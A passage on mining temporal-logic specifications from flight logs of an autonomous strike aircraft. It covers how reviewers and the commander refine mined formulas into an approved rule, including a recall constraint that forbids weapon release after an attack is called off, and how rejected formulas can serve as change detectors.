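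| A violation cannot cause serious harm | Fixed limits, a block on weapon releases, the pilot's switch | Only after approval, as a rule for the block |
| The argument still holds after an update | Repeated tests, comparison with the old version | As a change detector, even without approval |

From Logs A and B, an exact miner would first propose **X** **X** *e*, "half of the hostile aircraft are down at step 2". The reviewers would find no parent for it in the commander's objective, because the commander never mentioned step 2. A template miner would propose ¬*r* **U** *e*, which has a parent. The reviewers could then ask the commander about two doubtful flights. In one, the striker hits the target with a single weapon and goes home early. In the other, it fires three of its four weapons early.

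If the commander accepts the flight with the single weapon, "until" has to become weak until. If the commander rejects the flight with three early releases, *r* is the wrong proposition. The team could replace it with *k*, "the striker has fewer than two weapons left", and would then have to label all the old logs again. The hazard analysis adds a rule about recall that neither log could have supplied. With *c* for "the commander has called off the attack" and *w* for "a weapon leaves the striker at this step", the approved rule is

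(¬*k* **W** *e*) ∧ **G**(*c* → **G** ¬*w*).

The team leaves out **F** *h*, the requirement to hit the target, because it concerns success and a recalled flight would violate it. It also leaves out **G** *s* because the striker's survival depends partly on the enemy. Both can go into a separate performance assessment.

Only the clause with *k* began as a mined formula, and the review changed both its proposition and its operator. The rejected formula **X** **X** *e* can still help detect changes. If it held in every run of a scenario with the old software and fails in that scenario after an update, the timing of the engagement has changed, and an engineer should find out why before the next flight.
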